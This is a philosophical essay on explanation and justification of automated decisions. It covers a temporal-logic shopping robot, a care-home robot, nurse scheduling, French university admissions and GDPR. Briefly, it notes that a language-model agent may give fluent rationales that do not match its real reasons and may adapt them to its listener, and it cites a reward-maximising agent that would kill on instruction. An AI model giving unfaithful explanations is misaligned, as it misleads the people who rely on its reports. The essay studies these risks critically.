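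On interpretative theories, a reason explanation shows a decision in a positive light from the decision-maker's perspective. Graff argues that whoever gives the explanation must then be able to answer further normative questions about the decision-maker accurately, and that the decision-maker must have recognisable concerns and beliefs. If we ask a person why snow should count as evidence of a wolf, she might say that wolves live in cold places. For the wolf classifier, we can say only that the wolves in its training photographs usually stood in snow. This explains why the classifier relies on snow, but it does not show that reliance in a positive light from anyone's perspective.

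Zerilli can reply that he claims only that something in machines plays the part of beliefs and desires when we interpret and predict their behaviour, not that machines literally have them. But he concedes that a classifier's desires are rather trivial, because its goal is little more than to produce the kind of output it produces. This concession helps Graff, because a system with no concerns beyond issuing scores has no perspective from which one score would look better than another.

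Dennett's discussion of thermostats suggests that a machine can have concerns to a greater or lesser degree. Engineers could connect a simple thermostat to a water tank or a train, and its states would regulate water or speed just as well as heat. Each added ability, such as seeing people shivering, hearing complaints about the cold, choosing fuel or checking for draughts, would make the thermostat suitable for fewer other jobs and make it more natural to say that its states are about the warmth of the room. If Dennett is right, Graff's objection is strong against the wolf classifier but weaker against machines that have many connected ways of perceiving and acting.

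Graff recommends treating the outputs of explainable AI as, for example, causal explanations, and warns that talk of reasons may create false expectations and lead users to rely too much on the systems. Herbert might hear that the system was worried about April leaving, and assume that it would reconsider, as a colleague would, on learning that she had just bought a house nearby. With a classifier, he loses very little by following Graff's recommendation. He can learn in causal terms which facts lowered April's score, by how much and in what combinations, and decide for himself whether those facts are good reasons.

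*Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability* avoids the problem by arguing that the law is concerned with an institution's justifying reasons, which its officials can reconstruct, and not with any individual's motives. Herbert's company could then justify rejecting April even if the hiring system had no reasons of its own. But if the system had marked her down for her race, a reconstruction that cited her likely departure would be a rationalisation.

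### Three ways to build the same robot

The dispute has different consequences for different kinds of machine. Suppose the manufacturer of the father's care robot could have built it in three ways.

The robot might be a planner with explicit rules that compares its possible actions against a ranked list of norms. Its software then represents the danger and contains a norm about preventing harm, ranked above confidentiality. If an engineer reverses the ranking, the robot keeps the secret. This is about as close as a machine comes to meeting Davidson's requirement that the reason cause the action. Baum and colleagues could read the reasons and their strengths directly from the program. Zerilli notes that for simple systems like this, an explanation in terms of beliefs and desires may already be a deep account of how they operate.

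Graff makes a broader argument that, unlike the one about black-box models, applies directly to the planner. In *Decision-makers without Reasons*, a 2026 dissertation, Graff holds that no AI system of today or the foreseeable future has moral reasons, because none shares our "form of life", Wittgenstein's phrase. On this view, protecting the father would not be a moral reason for the planner, whatever its program contains. The dissertation nevertheless develops a formal logic in which reasons are the premises of rules that allow exceptions, with numbers attached so that several reasons can add up. Graff also thinks that machines without moral reasons might still respond to morally relevant features in limited domains. The father can therefore get an accurate account of the planner's priorities whether or not the planner has moral reasons.

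The robot might instead use a classifier, trained on thousands of past cases, that sorts situations by whether they call for a message to the family. Zerilli would accept the explanation that the robot believes three missed doses of heart medicine are dangerous, as long as this predicts when it sends messages. Baum and colleagues would also want to know how much the missed doses weighed against the request for secrecy. For Graff, the missed doses caused the message but were not anyone's reason for sending it. Graff's description is safer here, because it doesn't suggest that the classifier understands what a stroke is or why a secret matters. On any of these views, someone still has to check that the missed doses made the difference, rather than, say, the time of day when hospital staff in the old records made their calls.

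The hardest case is an agent built on a language model, which states its reasons in words. It tells the father that another missed dose could have caused a stroke and that his life matters more than his privacy. Unlike the classifier, it can also explain what a stroke is, why privacy matters and what would have changed its decision, so it seems to meet much of Graff's interpretative condition. But its answers must also be accurate, and the mismatched rationales in *Follow the Norm* show why fluency is poor evidence of accuracy. Zerilli thought we could assume good faith in the systems he discussed because they were too simple to have deceptive motives. We can't safely assume the same of an agent that can adapt its explanation to its listener.

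*From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose* (Muhammad) suggests a further standard, taken from the philosopher Robert Brandom, by which giving a reason means taking on a commitment. A speaker whose commitments conflict can lose the right to them, and has to repair or withdraw what they said. Muhammad uses this standard to ask whether the language model Claude Sonnet is giving reasons or only producing "reason-shaped prose" in a short answer on whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends.

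Brandom's standard and Peters's point about self-regulation both suggest testing what the agent does after it gives its reason. Suppose the father's tablets were vitamins, with everything else unchanged. An agent that broke his confidence to prevent a stroke should now keep his secret. If it messages the daughter anyway, the danger it cited was not needed to produce the message, however well it describes strokes. If it keeps the secret, and treats danger and privacy consistently in other cases, Dennett would have good reason to say that it acts for the reason it gives. Answering Davidson's question about what caused the message would still require evidence from inside the model, since the agent might be tracking something that only accompanies danger, such as the word "heart" on the label.

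## Can one answer both explain and justify?

A planner that chooses by comparing its options against ranked norms can report that comparison when someone asks about its choice. Since the comparison produced the choice, an accurate report of it explains the choice. The report also justifies the choice if the norms and their ranking are acceptable. Researchers at Tufts University have built software that answers questions this way.

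*Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019) uses a simulated shopping trip as an example. A robot's owner wants a watch and a pair of glasses but has given the robot enough money for only one of them. The robot could take both without paying, but it has a rule against shoplifting. It buys the glasses, leaves the watch and goes home, where the owner questions it.

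### The rules in temporal logic

The robot's software expresses its rules in temporal logic, which adds symbols for time to ordinary logic. The robot has an errand rule and a theft rule:

- Errand rule: ⟨x⟩ F(leave ∧ holding(x))
- Theft rule: ⟨x⟩ G¬(leave ∧ holding(x) ∧ ¬bought(x))

Here x stands for any item on sale. "Leave" is true when the robot leaves the shop, "holding(x)" while it holds x, and "bought(x)" once it has paid for x. The symbol ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". F means "at some present or future time step", and G means "at every present and future time step". The errand rule requires the robot to leave the shop at some point holding the item. The theft rule forbids it from ever leaving with an item it has not bought.

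The angle brackets make the planner count violations of the errand rule item by item, so one missing item is better than two. The robot cannot fully satisfy the rule without stealing. If the rule required the robot to bring home every item, with no counting, coming home with only the glasses would break it as much as coming home with nothing, and the robot would have no reason to buy anything.

Arnold and colleagues prefer temporal logic to a reward function, which would express the robot's objectives only as numbers. People can read and correct rules written in temporal logic, and its symbols are close enough in meaning to "always" and "eventually" that software can translate many of the rules into English.

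### Counting and ranking violations

The planner works out how many times each possible course of action would violate each rule. It multiplies the number of violations of a rule, vᵢ, by the rule's weight, wᵢ, and adds up the results for all the rules at the same priority level p:

Cₚ = Σ wᵢvᵢ

It compares two courses of action at the highest priority level first and moves down a level only if they tie. Rules can therefore be traded off only within a level, as with the charging robot.

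The theft rule has priority 1 and the errand rule has priority 0. Buying one item and stealing the other involves one theft, so the robot rejects that option without considering how many items would be missing. Neither buying one item nor leaving with nothing involves theft, so these options tie at priority 1. The robot buys one item because that leaves one missing instead of two. Its choice of the glasses over the watch is arbitrary.

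A designer could get the same behaviour without priority levels by giving the theft rule a very large weight. Kasenberg, Thielstrom and Scheutz (2020), in *Generating Explanations for Temporal Logic Planner Decisions*, point out that this weight would have to exceed the sum of all the lesser weights, and a designer may not know in advance how many objects the robot will meet. Separate levels also make it clear which rules the robot may not trade away. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) uses strict ranking in vehicles for a similar reason, so that engineers don't have to tune weights to ensure the most important rules take priority. It also recommends that a safety operator or an automated verification system approve any manoeuvre that deliberately breaks a rule.

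The ranking affects behaviour only when the robot cannot satisfy all its rules. If the owner had provided enough money for both items, the robot would have bought both, whichever rule ranked higher. The owner therefore could not learn from any number of well-funded shopping trips whether the robot would steal.

### How the robot answers "why?"

The owner can ask why any property of the robot's behaviour was true, as long as the software can express it in temporal logic. The algorithm first checks whether the property was true. If the owner asks why the robot didn't buy anything, the robot corrects the false premise by replying that it bought the glasses.

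If ψ was true, the algorithm checks whether it could have been false by planning again with "make ψ false" as the only goal. If the owner asks why the robot didn't buy everything, for example, the robot replies that it was impossible, because no plan can buy everything. It doesn't add that it lacked the money, because the algorithm doesn't look for why something is impossible.

If ψ could have been false, the algorithm restores the robot's ordinary rules and temporarily adds "make ψ false" as the highest-priority rule. The resulting plan is the best alternative, by the robot's own rules, in which ψ is false. The algorithm then compares this plan with what the robot did. One comparison is enough, because if the best alternative is no better than the robot's actual behaviour, no other alternative is either.

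For example, suppose the owner asks why the robot didn't leave the shop with everything, which it could have done by stealing. The robot replies that it could have, "but that would have broken more important rules". If the owner asks for details, the robot explains that it would have picked up both items, bought only the watch and left without paying for the glasses, and that this would be worse than leaving without the watch.

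The two courses of action can also tie. When asked why it bought the glasses, the robot replies that it could have avoided doing so and that this "would not have broken more important rules". In that case, it would have bought the watch. The robot is honest that its choice was arbitrary, whereas a less careful system might have invented a reason to prefer the glasses.

The phrase "more important rules" is not always accurate. The software uses it whenever the robot's actual behaviour was preferable to the alternative, for any reason. Suppose the owner asked why the robot bought anything at all. The best alternative would be to leave with nothing, which breaks the errand rule twice instead of once. The same rule is broken in both cases, but the robot would still say "more important rules". The owner would have to ask another question to find out the actual difference.

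The software also has more detailed evidence than the robot gives in conversation. In the 2020 paper, Kasenberg and colleagues describe how it finds the smallest set of facts that proves a rule violation. To prove a theft, for example, it needs a time step at which the robot had left the shop and was holding an item it had not bought. Someone who understood the rule but had not watched the robot could check the violation from those three facts.

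### Why the answer can do both jobs

Arnold and colleagues argue that the comparison accurately explains the robot's behavior because of how the planner works. Everything the robot does either helps it satisfy its rules as well as possible or is an arbitrary choice between equally good options. If every way of making ψ false would have been worse, the robot made ψ true for that reason. They add that the same fact "can form a justification", especially when the rules are safety constraints or social norms.

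The robot compares the alternative with its original plan using the same rules, weights and priorities that produced that plan. Only the comparison is new, so the answer is not a rationalisation, though it may look like one because the robot works out the alternative only after the owner asks. An engineer could confirm this by changing the ranking and checking that the robot's behaviour and its answer change together.

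The case for calling the answer a justification is weaker. In the 2020 paper, Kasenberg and colleagues write that it "functions as a justification" because it shows that the robot satisfied its own specifications at least as well as it would have under any alternative that made ψ false. This shows that the robot chose correctly given its rules, but not that the rules or their ranking were acceptable. The difference is easy to miss in the original example because nearly everyone agrees that a robot should come home without a watch rather than steal one.

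Arnold and colleagues recognize the distinction and say that an explanation that refers to norms should describe why the robot acted, not absolve it of blame. The shopping robot's answers are not manipulative in the sense Arnold and colleagues warn about, since its rules do guide it, but those rules could still be bad.

### The same answer from a robot that steals

Kasenberg and colleagues did not consider the following variations on their example, but their definitions determine what the robot would do. Suppose a designer reverses the priorities, so that the errand rule has priority 1 and the theft rule has priority 0. The robot now brings home both items, however many thefts that takes. It still steals no more than it needs to, so it pays for the glasses and steals the watch.

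The owner asks why the robot left the shop with something it had not bought. The algorithm finds that the robot could have avoided this by leaving the watch behind, but that would have violated the errand rule. The robot truthfully replies that the alternative "would have broken more important rules". If the owner asks how that would have been worse, the robot replies that leaving without the watch is worse than leaving with the watch unpaid for.

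This answer explains the theft as accurately as the honest robot's answer does. The errand rule did outrank the theft rule, and that ranking led to the theft. The cited norm is also the operative norm, so the robot's answer matches how it chose. But the answer doesn't justify the theft. Getting the owner's shopping is a legitimate goal that applied in the shop, but it doesn't outweigh the duty not to steal. We need a standard from outside the robot's own rules to reach that verdict.

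Part of the trouble is the word "important". The robot can truthfully use it to mean "higher in my ranking", while the owner may take it to mean "more important in fact". If the robot said instead that the alternative would have broken a rule it ranks higher, the owner would be more likely to take this as a report about the robot's settings and to wonder whether they are right.

A user can reverse the priorities without malice. In *Engaging in Dialogue about an Agent's Norms and Behaviors* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019), users can add rules by telling the robot what it must or must not do, and new rules take priority over old ones by default. An owner might first tell the robot never to leave with unpaid goods, and later tell it to leave with everything on the list. The errand would then outrank the ban on theft. Kasenberg and colleagues suggest that the robot could show how it would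 behave with the new rule at different priorities, and ask which is best. They also suggest making some moral rules impossible to remove, to protect them from malicious users. That protection would not help here, because the new rule outranks the ban on theft without removing it.

The robot may also steal if both rules have the same priority but different weights. Suppose the weight is 2 for each missing item and 1 for each stolen one. Paying for one item and leaving the other gives a total weight of 2, but paying for one and stealing the other gives only 1, so the robot steals. The table compares all the robot's options.

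| Course of action | Missing items | Stolen items | Rank with theft rule first | Rank with errand rule first | Cost with weights of 2 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for one, leave the other | 1 | 0 | 1st | 3rd | 2 |
| Leave with nothing | 2 | 0 | 2nd | 5th | 4 |
| Pay for one, steal the other | 0 | 1 | 3rd | 1st | 1 |
| Steal one, leave the other | 1 | 1 | 4th | 4th | 3 |
| Steal both | 0 | 2 | 5th | 2nd | 2 |

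The explanation is again accurate but fails as a justification. Unlike the robot with reversed priorities, this one would not commit three thefts to avoid one missing item. But its first answer would be the same, because the software refers to "more important rules" in both cases.

A much smaller mistake could also make the robot steal. In Arnold and colleagues' version of the example, both rules have a weight of 1, and only the priorities prevent theft. If a designer left out the priorities, paying for one item and leaving the other would carry the same penalty of 1 as paying for one and stealing the other. Whether the robot stole would then be arbitrary, like its choice between the glasses and the watch. If asked about a theft, it would truthfully say that avoiding it would not have broken more important rules.

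Weights can have unintended effects in more realistic systems too. Merhout and Inclezan (2026), in *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, describe a program that schedules hospital nurses. The penalty for understaffing a shift is 5 points plus the number of missing nurses, while the penalty for going against a nurse's preference is 3. They made the preference penalty lower because understaffing is a greater threat to the hospital's operations. But the preference penalty applies to each day separately, so if the program minimises the total penalty, it would leave a shift one nurse short, for 6 points, to avoid giving another nurse an unwanted shift on three days, for 9. The program could accurately explain that decision to a ward manager who still thought it indefensible.

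By asking a few follow-up questions, the thieving robot's owner can still learn that the robot considers a missing watch worse than a stolen one, and can then correct it. But the owner has to ask the right questions. When asked which rules it follows, the robot leaves out their priorities, so the honest robot and the thief would list the same rules.

Even the comparison of the watch with the theft shows only part of the ranking. A robot whose rules had equal priority, with a weight of 2 for theft and 1 for a missing item, would behave honestly in this shop and give the same answers as the original robot. But it would steal one item if doing so kept it from missing three others. The system lets the owner ask the robot to suppose different rules, but not a different shop.

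### How people rated the answers

In 2019, Kasenberg and colleagues tested the honest robot's answers on 90 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks; 89 provided usable data. Each participant read five short transcripts of conversations between a person and the robot, in one of three versions.

One version used the system's own answers, including its replies to follow-up questions. The researchers wrote a vague version by hand that gave only general statements, such as that the alternative would have broken more important rules. A literal version had the same content as the system's answers but translated the rules clumsily, word for word, from the logic, such as "always not leave the store and holding thing and not bought thing".

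After each transcript, participants used a five-point scale to rate how far they agreed with three statements: that they understood what the robot was trying to communicate, that they understood how it made decisions, and that they trusted its "ability to obey norms in a principled way". The version they read affected all three ratings:

| Rating | Overall effect of version | System's answers against literal version | System's answers against vague version |
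|---|---|---|---|
| Understood the message | F(2,86) = 14.26, p < .001 | p < .001 | p < .001 |
| Understood how it decides | F(2,86) = 16.82, p < .001 | p < .001 | p = .001 |
| Trusted it to obey norms | F(2,86) = 5.70, p = .005 | p = .004 | p = .060 |

The system's answers did better in every comparison, but their advantage in trust over the vague version was not statistically significant. The 2019 paper still counts the prediction about trust as confirmed. In 2020, Kasenberg and colleagues claimed an advantage in trust over only one of the two alternatives. They also warned against treating the study as evidence for the explanation algorithm, because the versions differed mainly in their wording.

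The study is good evidence that people find clear English easier to follow than translated logic, and that specific answers make them feel they understand the robot better. It doesn't show that they did understand it better, since nobody asked them to predict what the robot would do next. It also included no robot with bad priorities, so we can't tell whether participants would have trusted one less. A robot that always puts errands before honesty is in a sense principled, so the wording of the trust question might not have helped them express doubts about it.

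The study also did not compare the answers with no explanation at all. Winikoff (2026) made that comparison in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, using a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, both run by software that represents beliefs, desires and intentions. Some participants read full explanations, some read contrastive ones, and some read none. The contrastive explanations covered only why the machine did one thing instead of another. In the 104 responses that Winikoff analysed, contrastive explanations led to more trust than full ones, with median ratings of 3.5 against 3.0 for the robot and 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone. But neither kind led to significantly more trust than no explanation. In two of the six scenarios, people who read full explanations were less confident that the machine had acted correctly than people who read none.

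These results give some support to the shopping robot's practice of comparing its behaviour with a single alternative and adding detail only on request. They also suggest that the advantage in trust reported in 2019 may be partly due to how poor the other two versions were.

### What the accuracy depends on

Arnold and colleagues' argument that the explanation is accurate assumes that every action has only one possible outcome, and that the robot knows what each action will do and can observe everything relevant. They acknowledge these limits and say that removing them is essential for putting the method into a physical robot.

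If the robot's knowledge is wrong, its answers can be wrong too. Suppose the payment terminal rejects the owner's card and the robot doesn't notice. If someone asks why it didn't buy anything, it will reply that it bought the glasses. It planned an honest purchase, but it has left the shop with unpaid goods and will deny having broken the theft rule.

Chance creates a different problem. When each alternative has only one possible outcome, the robot can say what would have happened, but if buying an item sometimes fails, it can say only what might have happened. Kasenberg and colleagues' planner can handle chance by comparing average outcomes, but their explanation algorithm cannot. Strict priorities would also give odd results. If buying the glasses carried even a one-in-a-million risk of an accidental theft, the robot would come home with nothing, because no number of missing items could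 outweigh that risk. Its owner might reasonably think this was too cautious, even though the theft rule was ranked correctly.

Computing time can also limit accuracy. The running time of Kasenberg and colleagues' algorithms grows exponentially with the number of rules, among other factors. On a conference poster, they describe their planner as "impractical for nontrivial domains".

A system that stops searching early can make claims its search doesn't support, as the nurse-scheduling program does. A user asks why a nurse, Howard, did not get the day shift on 8 February. The program forces Howard into that shift and looks for the best schedule it can find. The full search would take too long, so the program stops after a time limit, which Merhout and Inclezan set at five seconds, and uses the latest schedule it found. In that schedule, another nurse, Yanni, gets a night shift instead of the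 day shift she prefers. The program then reports that all possible schedules with Howard on the day shift would violate policies, although it has not ruled out a schedule that violates none. An added note that other schedules may violate different policies doesn't correct this mistake.

Merhout and Inclezan showed this explanation and a simpler one to 12 people. Three-quarters said each made sense without rereading, and about 42 per cent wanted more information about Howard's case. The survey measured whether people could follow the explanations, and participants could not have detected that the search was incomplete.

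### "Justified" by the agent's own principle

The value-driven agent, the care robot from earlier, uses a different method but has a similar limitation. *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* describes how it chooses between six actions, such as charging its battery, reminding the patient to take medicine and warning the patient that it will notify an overseer. The robot scores each action on seven duties, with positive numbers for satisfying a duty and negative numbers for violating it.

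The agent ranks the actions using a principle that software learned from cases in which ethicists agreed which of two actions was ethically preferable. The principle has ten clauses, each of which states how much better or worse one action may be than another on each duty and still be preferable.

Suppose the patient has refused medicine, and the agent compares warning the patient with charging its own battery. Warning scores 1 on minimising harm and charging scores −1, so warning is better by 2. Warning is worse by 1 on each of two other duties, staying ready for work and respecting autonomy. One of the clauses requires an advantage of at least 1 on minimising harm and allows a disadvantage of up to 4 on each of the other two. Warning also meets the clause's remaining conditions, so it is preferable.

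The agent's explanation uses formal argumentation, a branch of logic in which arguments can attack and defeat one another. The argument for charging rests on the assumption that charging has acceptable ethical consequences. The consequences of warning, together with the clause, attack that assumption. Nothing attacks the argument for warning, so warning is "justified". A patient who asks why the robot didn't charge can therefore learn which duty determined the choice and which duties it outweighed.

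The paper proves that an action is justified in this sense exactly when it comes first in some ordering of the actions by the agent's principle. The agent also chooses its actions this way, so every action it selects is automatically justified. The proof would still hold if the ethicists had judged poorly, or if the software had generalised badly from good judgments. By the same definition, the thieving robot's theft would be justified, because it came first under that robot's priorities.

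The value-driven agent has one advantage over the thieving robot, because its priorities come from cases on which ethicists agreed. This gives people some reason to accept its ranking, at least in situations close to those cases. But the explanation doesn't include the cases, and the paper leaves it to future work to represent how the principle relates to them. Until then, a patient who objects to the warning can find out which clause favoured it, but not which judgments the clause came from or whether the ethicists considered a situation like hers.

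## What must a justification show, and to whom?

Under the value-driven agent's definition, an action is justified when the agent's own principle ranks it first. A patient who objects to the agent's warning may also want reasons she could accept herself, or want to know whether warning her was in fact right. A choice can meet any one of three standards while failing the other two: it can fit the machine's rules, be accepted by the people it affects, or be right.

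Suppose two residents of a care home ring for the night robot within a minute of each other. Mr Brandt rings first and needs help getting to the toilet. Mrs Adler has fallen and may have broken her hip. One of the robot's norms is to answer calls in order, and another is to go first to whoever is in most danger, so it has to violate one of them. Assume it ought to go to Mrs Adler.

If the designers ranked order above danger, the robot goes to Mr Brandt. This choice follows the robot's rules exactly, but it is wrong, and neither resident accepts it after hearing what happened.

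Now suppose the designers ranked danger first, but a software fault makes the robot skip the comparison and go to the nearest room, which is Mr Brandt's. The manager falsely says that the robot had already called a nurse to Mrs Adler and could have done nothing more for her itself. Both residents believe this and accept the choice, even though it was wrong and broke the robot's rules.

The same fault could also lead the robot to do the right thing. In a home where order ranks first and Mrs Adler has the nearest room, the faulty robot goes to her. The residents of this home believe so strongly in waiting one's turn that even Mrs Adler thinks the robot should have gone to Mr Brandt. The choice was right, even though it broke the robot's rules and satisfied no one.

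A technician can check whether a machine's choice follows the rules, and a survey can measure whether people accept it, but deciding whether the choice was right requires moral argument.

### Reasons that people can accept

Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026) develop the acceptance standard in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, where they distinguish explanation from justification by purpose. An explanation helps people understand how a decision was made, while a justification aims at the recipient's reasoned acceptance. They take this aim from the legal theorist Chaïm Perelman, who judged an argument by whether it wins over the people it addresses, and from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, whose theory of communicative action concerns how people reach agreement by exchanging reasons.

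Suppose a bank has refused a loan because the applicant's income was below its threshold. To justify the refusal, the bank might say that the threshold keeps people out of debts they couldn't afford, that it follows regulatory guidelines, and that applicants just below it can ask for another assessment when their income changes. A reasonable person could accept these reasons and still be disappointed.

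Henin and Le Métayer hold that a justification must refer to an external norm, such as a law or an ethical principle. Tajouri and colleagues drop this requirement. They ask whether the recipient comes to accept the reasons through an exchange of arguments, so the same reasons might justify a decision to one person and not to another.

They distinguish four models of explanation and justification. The technical model relies on sound science and engineering, the norm-oriented model on laws or moral standards, and the expressive model on sincere motives and values. In the communicative model, both sides exchange arguments and look for the best one.

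The same model can require different content for explanation and for justification. A norm-oriented explanation has to name the norms that the designers followed, whereas a norm-oriented justification can appeal to any norm that the decision complies with, including one that "did not play any role" in the design. Tajouri and colleagues see this as an advantage, because the speaker can choose a norm that the listener shares. But it is a drawback for someone trying to learn a machine's priorities, because the cited norm may not be one that the designers followed.

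### University admissions in France

Tajouri and colleagues apply their framework to French universities, which traditionally admitted anyone with the school-leaving diploma. From 2009, a national system called APB assigned places using applicants' ranked choices. In crowded subjects such as medicine and law, universities often had to choose between equally good candidates by lottery. In December 2017, France's highest administrative court stressed that the lotteries had no legal basis.

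In 2018, the government replaced APB with Parcoursup, which matches applicants to programmes using the Gale–Shapley algorithm. This algorithm looks for a stable matching, in which no applicant and programme would both prefer each other to their assigned matches. Each university or department still sets its own academic criteria. Some sort the applications by hand and others use local algorithms, which makes the process look opaque to applicants.

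Rejected applicants can appeal to a regional commission, which handles about 23,000 appeals a year, or write to the university. A single department may receive 500 to 1,000 letters a year, and universities often send standard replies. Tajouri and colleagues find that the answers mostly fail as justifications, though for different reasons in each model.

| Model | What the authorities offer | What rejected applicants want |
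|---|---|---|
| Technical | Help with how the algorithm works | Advice on which courses to apply for |
| Norm-oriented | Assurance that the system is legal | Admission by merit |
| Expressive | Efficient matching of preferences and places | Contact with a person who will consider their case |
| Communicative | Hardly any opportunity for discussion | A chance to argue their case and hear the real reasons |

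In the norm-oriented case, the two sides are talking about different norms. Pointing to the law shows that the state may select students this way, but a school-leaver with excellent marks wants to know why a university rejected a good student.

Some of the official reasons are also untrue. Tajouri and colleagues draw on a 2024 book by Allouch and Espagno-Abadie, in which the director of a master's programme in law says that the programme selects students by their grades, although regulations forbid this. The admissions platform records that the rejected applicants reached only a "satisfactory level" and the successful ones an "excellent level". An applicant convinced by this wording would accept the decision without learning that it was based on grades.

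The head of a psychology department told Allouch and Espagno-Abadie that relying on grades instead of motivation was "more practical and more protective for teaching teams". This may well be an accurate explanation, but few rejected applicants would accept it as a justification.

The case is good evidence that people can learn how an algorithm works, and that it is legal, and still be unconvinced. Tajouri and colleagues propose real dialogue as the remedy, but the case is weaker evidence for that because they didn't compare applicants who had a conversation with applicants who got a form letter. An applicant's refusal to accept a decision also doesn't show that the decision was wrong. The same head of department admitted that very good candidates may miss out because there are so few places, and justifying the decisions better would not change that shortage.

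### Can a bad argument justify a decision?

If a justification succeeds by winning acceptance, a dishonest one can succeed too. Tajouri and colleagues give the example of a company whose software rejects job applicants who live outside an affluent neighbourhood. The company says it hires locally to support the local economy and strengthen community ties, but this responsible-sounding reason may hide a wish to exclude people from poorer or more ethnically diverse areas. Kolářová and Schmude similarly warn that when there is no evidence of how a system works, its owners can adjust a justification to satisfy readers while the system discriminates. They add that readers more easily accept whatever confirms their existing views.

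As Tajouri and colleagues present it, Habermas's idea of communicative rationality offers a reply. Acceptance counts only if people reach it in an impartial discussion where everyone is looking for the best argument. A justification succeeds if people can endorse its reasons "through reasoned deliberation", even when the outcome is bad for them. The company with the address filter avoids such a discussion by hiding its motive. If applicants could question the company, they might ask why it rejects people from a poorer street nearer the office, or people who are willing to move. If the company had no good answer, they would have reason to withdraw their agreement.

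This reply also rules out the manager's lie about the nurse. But it replaces people's actual acceptance with the acceptance they would give after a fair discussion, which no satisfaction survey can measure. The discussion must also start from the facts, such as which addresses the filter rejects, so this kind of justification depends on an accurate explanation.

A harder case is the home where everyone believes in waiting their turn. Suppose the residents know all the facts, discuss them fairly and still agree that the robot should have gone to Mr Brandt. One could argue that their agreement settles what is right for their home, especially as Mrs Adler shares it, or that a whole community can be sincerely mistaken about how much an injured person's safety matters.

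A 2019 report for the European Parliament, which Tajouri and colleagues discuss, sets a demanding version of the standard, based on the work of Habermas and the political philosopher John Rawls. It calls for justifications that rest on standards all members of a democratic society could reasonably accept. This excludes a good deal of prejudice and deception, but applying it requires a way to decide what is reasonable without just counting who agrees.

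### Explaining why a choice is right

Knoks and Slavkovik approach rightness through metanormative theory, the branch of philosophy that studies concepts such as "right", "good" and "reason" in morality and other domains. They adopt the philosopher Väyrynen's idea of a normative explanation, which is a true answer to why something has its normative status.

Going to Mrs Adler first was right because she might have broken her hip, and this outweighed Mr Brandt's place in the queue. The explanation is normative rather than causal, because it would be just as true if a fault had sent the robot to her. Its truth also doesn't depend on anyone's agreement, so a false explanation can't replace it just by being persuasive.

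We can also ask why a possible broken hip is a reason to help someone. Knoks and Slavkovik point out that this question needs a different kind of answer, which has to come from a moral theory. A utilitarian might appeal to the consequences of leaving her on the floor, and a Kantian to respect for her dignity. They can disagree and still agree that the robot should go to her because she might be badly hurt. The care home could therefore defend the robot's choice to residents with different moral outlooks without first choosing a moral theory.

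Explaining why the choice was right doesn't make the faulty robot's response justified in Knoks and Slavkovik's sense. Like the donor who gave because doctors have brown eyes, the robot responded to an irrelevant fact, how near Mrs Adler's room was.

Knoks and Slavkovik are mainly interested in agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. They complain that an agent trained this way on human feedback can offer no better justification than that "it maximized the reward". Whether that justifies the agent's choice at all depends on what the reward represents.

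They illustrate the problem with an example by Abel and colleagues called "Cake or Death". An agent doesn't know whether it is ethical to bake a cake for three people or to kill them. Baking earns a reward of 1 if baking is the ethical option, and killing earns 3 if killing is. The agent can ask a companion which option is ethical, and its best policy is to ask and then act on the answer. If the answer is killing, the agent kills three people and earns the highest reward available, so its choice fully meets its own standard.

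Knoks and Slavkovik prefer a design by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, in which each value has its own reward function and the agent satisfies the values in order of rank. Because the values stay separate, an observer can talk about different moral reasons for an action. But the ranking is the same in every situation. The drowning child's welfare outweighed the dinner promise, but according to Knoks and Slavkovik, most philosophers think that a promise can outweigh welfare in other cases.

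A fixed ranking would cause trouble in the care home too. If danger always outranks order, a resident with a slight risk of a bruise could keep Mr Brandt waiting all night. The robot's ranking can give the right result when Mrs Adler falls and the wrong one an hour later, so a sound justification of one choice doesn't justify the ranking that produced it.

### What people need besides the mechanism

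Kolářová and Schmude say that to argue with a decision, people need to know how the software weighed their data, and also what the system is for, how the institution uses it and which values guided its design. People tend to see an automated system as carrying out the intentions of the institution behind it, so they also judge it by those intentions. In research that Kolářová and Schmude review, people affected by automated decisions were particularly concerned about fairness, informed consent and ethics.

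They use "justification" to mean an account of the norms and values that guide the use of the whole system, rather than a defence that software generates for a single output. They recommend that a justification describe those norms, present several points of view, invite readers to challenge it, and suit the relationship between the institution and the reader.

Kolářová and Schmude's example is a system that the Austrian employment agency planned to use to rate jobseekers' employability, until Austria stopped it in 2020. To answer whether a wrong rating could harm someone, they would show jobseekers arguments on both sides. To answer which ethical principles guided the system's development, they would list the agency's own principles, perhaps with a separate sheet on whether the agency follows them in practice. That sheet is probably the most important part, because an agency can publish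 good principles and then ignore them.

Kolářová and Schmude present an argument rather than new data, but they cite a 2019 study by Lee and colleagues that supports it. Lee's team and a local community designed an algorithm for distributing donated food, and the people affected chose which values it should prioritise, such as income, travel time and access to food. Helping to set the priorities made them more willing to accept decisions that sent a donation elsewhere, so their acceptance did not depend only on a well-worded message afterwards.

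Even so, Kolářová and Schmude think institutions should do most of the checking for bad systems, rather than leaving it to the people those systems affect. They compare relying on affected people to cookie notices, which make users responsible and lead many to disengage.

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, shows why an explanation given to one person may not be enough to justify a decision. Someone who learns that their credit application was rejected because they lacked a long-term loan history can try to change the result next time. But judging whether the lender treats people fairly requires knowing how it applies its criteria across the population. Taylor adds that an explanation detailed enough to help the applicant may still reveal too little about the system's wider social harm. A regulator may therefore need evidence that would not help the applicant.

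### What European law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. The Court of Justice of the European Union sets out the rules in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). Article 22 allows such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person has the right to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision.

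Articles 13 and 14 require organisations to tell people about such decision-making, and Article 15 gives people a right to ask about it. All three require "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the significance and expected consequences of the processing for the person. A right to "an explanation of the decision reached" appears only in Recital 71, part of the introductory text that helps courts interpret the articles.

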